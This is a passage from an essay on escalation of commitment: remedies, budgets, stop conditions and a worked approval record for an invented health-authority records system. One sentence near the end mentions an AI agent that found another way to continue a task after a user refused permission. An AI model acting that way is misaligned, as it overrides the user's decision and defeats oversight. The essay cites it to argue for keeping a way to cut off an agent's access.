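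A successor's detachment may not last. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises two experiments in which people escalated most when they had set the goal themselves, less when others had assigned it and least when they had inherited it. Responsibility did not explain the difference. This suggests that a new director who begins by setting new targets could become attached to them.

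### Accountability and closer monitoring

A manager whose bonus depends on a project's success has a reason to keep it going. Judging the manager on how carefully they decide, whatever the result, should remove that reason. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* and found this "process accountability" among the three most effective.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication of this finding, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and the second made people more strongly accountable. Neither found an effect. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* proposes that process accountability first makes people weigh information more fairly and only later makes them stop. If so, an experiment with a single decision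 could miss the benefit. An approver shouldn't count on the benefit until someone shows that it arrives later.

Another of the three remedies was to make bad outcomes less threatening. The failed replication did not concern this remedy, but the engineering firm's managers were most likely to continue when the feedback reassured them. They also saw less risk in continuing, so perhaps they took praise for the original decision as a sign that the project was still promising. This is only a guess at how to reconcile the two results, but if it is right, an organisation could instead promise that stopping won't hurt anyone's career, without commenting on the decision to start. The deal that ended the Shoreham nuclear project similarly made stopping less threatening for a whole company.

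Organisations can also watch struggling projects more closely. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's risk rating when the bank was likely to intervene, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers. Lenders who want to keep control have a reason to avoid giving a bad rating if it leads to closer monitoring.

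Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found a related problem in 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers, whose pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, proposed more favourable ratings when a second person had to approve them. Approvers expected this and marked the ratings down, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. Experienced loan officers exaggerated the parts of a rating that approvers were least likely to correct. Requiring a second person's approval did not make the ratings more informative.

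At two of these banks almost no ratings needed approval, and at three nearly all did, so the comparison is partly between banks with different policies. It still suggests that requiring another person to approve a plan can achieve little if all the information comes from the person proposing it. The approver should choose the measure of progress in advance and have someone outside the project team do the measuring.

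### Budgets and stop conditions

In his 1995 work on the reverse sunk cost effect, Chip Heath argued that people set a mental budget for a project, add up what they spend and resist going over it, even when the next euro would be well spent. On this view, people escalate mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track the cost. A written budget should therefore help most with costs that nobody is adding up, such as staff time.

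The same theory predicts that budgets will make people stop too early. For example, the patient-records system has eight steps budgeted at €10 million each. If it has used €60 million when the last two steps turn out to cost €15 million each, a strict €80 million budget would end the project, because the total would reach €90 million. If the chance of success is still 60%, continuing is worth €30 million (60 − 30) and stopping costs €5 million, so enforcing the budget loses €35 million on average. It is better to treat an overrun as a reason to decide again whether to continue, and to reserve strict limits for teams whose forecasts have already failed.

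Minimum targets were the third of the remedies that worked best in Simonson and Staw's study. If a project missed its target, the policy was supposed to change. The failed replication concerned accountability, so it is not evidence against targets, but FORRT lists no other replication that could support them. Targets should help because people choose them before they have money or pride at stake. Like budgets, though, they can end a good project after one bad month.

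Whoever sets a target needs to state what happens if the project misses it. "Review if results are poor" resembles the "ask" setting in Yan's experiment, where people mostly said yes when asked. The target should also be measurable. "Stop if the chance of success is below 55%" is the correct rule after two steps of the records system, but that chance has to be estimated, and a hopeful manager can always estimate 60%.

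A stop condition can also deal with slow decline. In the earlier example, where the chance of success fell from 85% by ten points a step, the approver spent all 80 for a 5% chance. If the approver had agreed beforehand to stop if the chance fell by ten points in each of the first two steps, the loss would have been 25 instead of an expected 75.

The rule would also produce false alarms. If the chance would have stayed at 65% after the second step, continuing was worth +5, and stopping wastes 10. If the decline would have continued, stopping saves 50. The rule is worth having if the decline has more than a one-in-six chance of continuing, because

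50*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

when *p* is above 1/6. This is arithmetic about one invented plan, and no experiment has shown that approvers would keep to such a rule.

### Reflection, motivation and regret

Telling people to think harder is easy, but it may not help them stop. The encyclopedia entry *Sunk cost fallacy* cites Ronayne and colleagues for the claim that cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, can reduce sunk cost behaviour. However, Białek and colleagues found no relation between cognitive reflection and escalation in Staw's case. Even if reflective people are less prone to the effect, reminding others to reflect may not help them. Nickel and colleagues summarise an experiment with 366 people in which negative feelings increased escalation, and deciding in a rational way increased it further among people who had those feelings. Someone who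 feels bad about a project may use careful reasoning to find arguments for keeping it.

Another approach is to change what people are trying to achieve. Psychologists distinguish a promotion focus, on gains and growth, from a prevention focus, on safety and avoiding losses. Molden and Hui reported in 2011 that a promotion focus reduced escalation in two experiments with 238 people. People with a prevention focus escalated as usual if they were responsible for the first decision. An approver might therefore ask what else the money could achieve before asking how to avoid a loss.

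That question may work less well late in a plan. Barsky and Zyphur (2016), in *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity*, argue that the two kinds of focus give people different motives for escalating. According to Nickel and colleagues' summary, people with a promotion focus escalated more when a project was close to completion. So a prompt about gains could help after the second of eight steps but do harm after the seventh.

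Regret can also lead people either to continue or to stop. Nickel and colleagues asked 126 managers to imagine reviewing a new airbag sensor. Their company had spent €15.68 million on it and would have to spend another €3 million to launch it. The forecasts missed all three of the company's targets, and the expected profit of €250,000 a year would take 12 years to repay the launch. Before deciding, the managers read about a mistake they had made in the scenario with an earlier brake sensor. One group read that they had backed a product that failed, and the other that they had advised against a product and a competitor had then succeeded with something similar.

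Managers who had wrongly stopped the brake sensor were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale (*p* = 0.036), a fairly small effect. Every group had made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether one failure made people persist or the other made them stop.

In a second study, 176 managers made the earlier decision themselves, so the researchers could not assign the mistakes at random. Managers who had backed a failure expected more regret about continuing, which reduced escalation among those with a weak prevention focus. Managers who had stopped too soon expected more regret about stopping, which increased escalation among those with a strong promotion focus. The second result is hard to reconcile with Molden and Hui's, and suggests that encouraging a promotion focus could increase escalation in someone who has recently abandoned a project that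 would have succeeded.

Before deciding, an approver could imagine both the regret of finishing a useless system and the regret of cancelling one that would have worked. This might stop the most recent mistake from dominating the decision, but the experiments did not test it as a remedy.

### An approval record for the records system

The health authority's approver can put some of this in writing before spending any money. Suppose the first two steps are a pilot at two clinics. The approver thinks the pilot has a 70% chance of going well, after which the system would have a 95% chance of success. If the pilot goes badly, that chance falls to 10%, and the authority can then close the project for €5 million, including the cost of returning the clinics to the old system. The dates and figures in this record are invented.

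| Item | What the approver writes down | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stop condition | Halt on 30 June if fewer than 1,900 of 2,000 test records match the old system | Tested: minimum targets in Simonson and Staw's experiment, with no known replication. The figure itself is a judgement. |
| Who measures | The authority's auditors, with a different auditor due after step 4 | Inferred from bank lending |
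| Who may stop | The finance director, acting alone, who did not propose the system | Tested, with mixed results |
| Fresh decision | Work pauses after steps 2 and 5, and whenever the budget overruns, until the finance director chooses in writing to continue or close | Inferred from Rubin and colleagues' crossword experiment and Heath's theory |
| Rollback | "The clinics return to the old system in three weeks and keep their corrected addresses" | Inferred from doubling-back aversion |
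| Chance that rollback is possible | 95%, from a rehearsal before step 1 | Can be tested directly |
| Chance that the authority would choose it | 40%, from past projects | An estimate, with no tested method |

The finance director needs the authority to stop the project. Shugart's finance staff wanted to drop the disk drive, but someone else could overrule them. If an AI agent moves the records, the director also needs a way to cut off its access, since at least one agent has found another way to continue after a user refused permission. The director should also hear from someone outside the project, because Nickel and colleagues cite research in which a team's recommendation made entrepreneurs more likely to persist with a losing project.

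The pause protects the authority if nobody is paying attention, because work no longer continues by default. But if continuing requires action and closing does not, the urge to act that Feldman and Wong found after bad news could favour continuing. The director must therefore record either choice in writing, with the future costs of both options on the same page. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

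The stop condition should be hard to override, but not impossible. After step 2, closing a system with a 95% chance of success loses €40 million on average, and finishing one with a 10% chance loses €45 million, so the two mistakes are about equally bad. If the auditors find that a faulty test caused the mismatches, the director should be able to repeat the test once, by a fixed date. A second repeat would need someone else's approval.

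The last two rows need separate entries because engineers can establish the first but know little about the second. The authority can estimate the second from its own history. If ten past projects clearly met the conditions for stopping and it stopped four of them in time, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate. The chance that a bad pilot leads to reversal is then 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%.

This figure can decide whether to approve the plan at all. If the pilot goes well, the project is worth 95 − 80 = +15. If it goes badly, closing after step 2 costs 25, while carrying on to the end costs 80 for a 10% chance of 100, a loss of 70. With a chance *q* of reversal after a bad pilot, the plan is worth

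0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × [−25*q* − 70(1 − *q*)] = 13.5*q* − 10.5.

An approver who uses only the engineers' 95% values the plan at +€2.3 million and approves it. At 38%, the plan's value is −€5.4 million, and the approver should refuse it. The plan breaks even when *q* is about 78%, so even if the rollback works 95% of the time, the authority would have to choose it in 82% of the cases where it was needed.

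The stop condition, the pause and the director's power are all meant to raise that 40%, but no study shows by how much. The authority would have to find out by recording what happens each time a project meets its stop condition. If it stopped the next six such projects, its record would rise to 10 out of 16, or 63%. That would still be below 82% unless the approver gave more weight to the projects that had followed the new rules.
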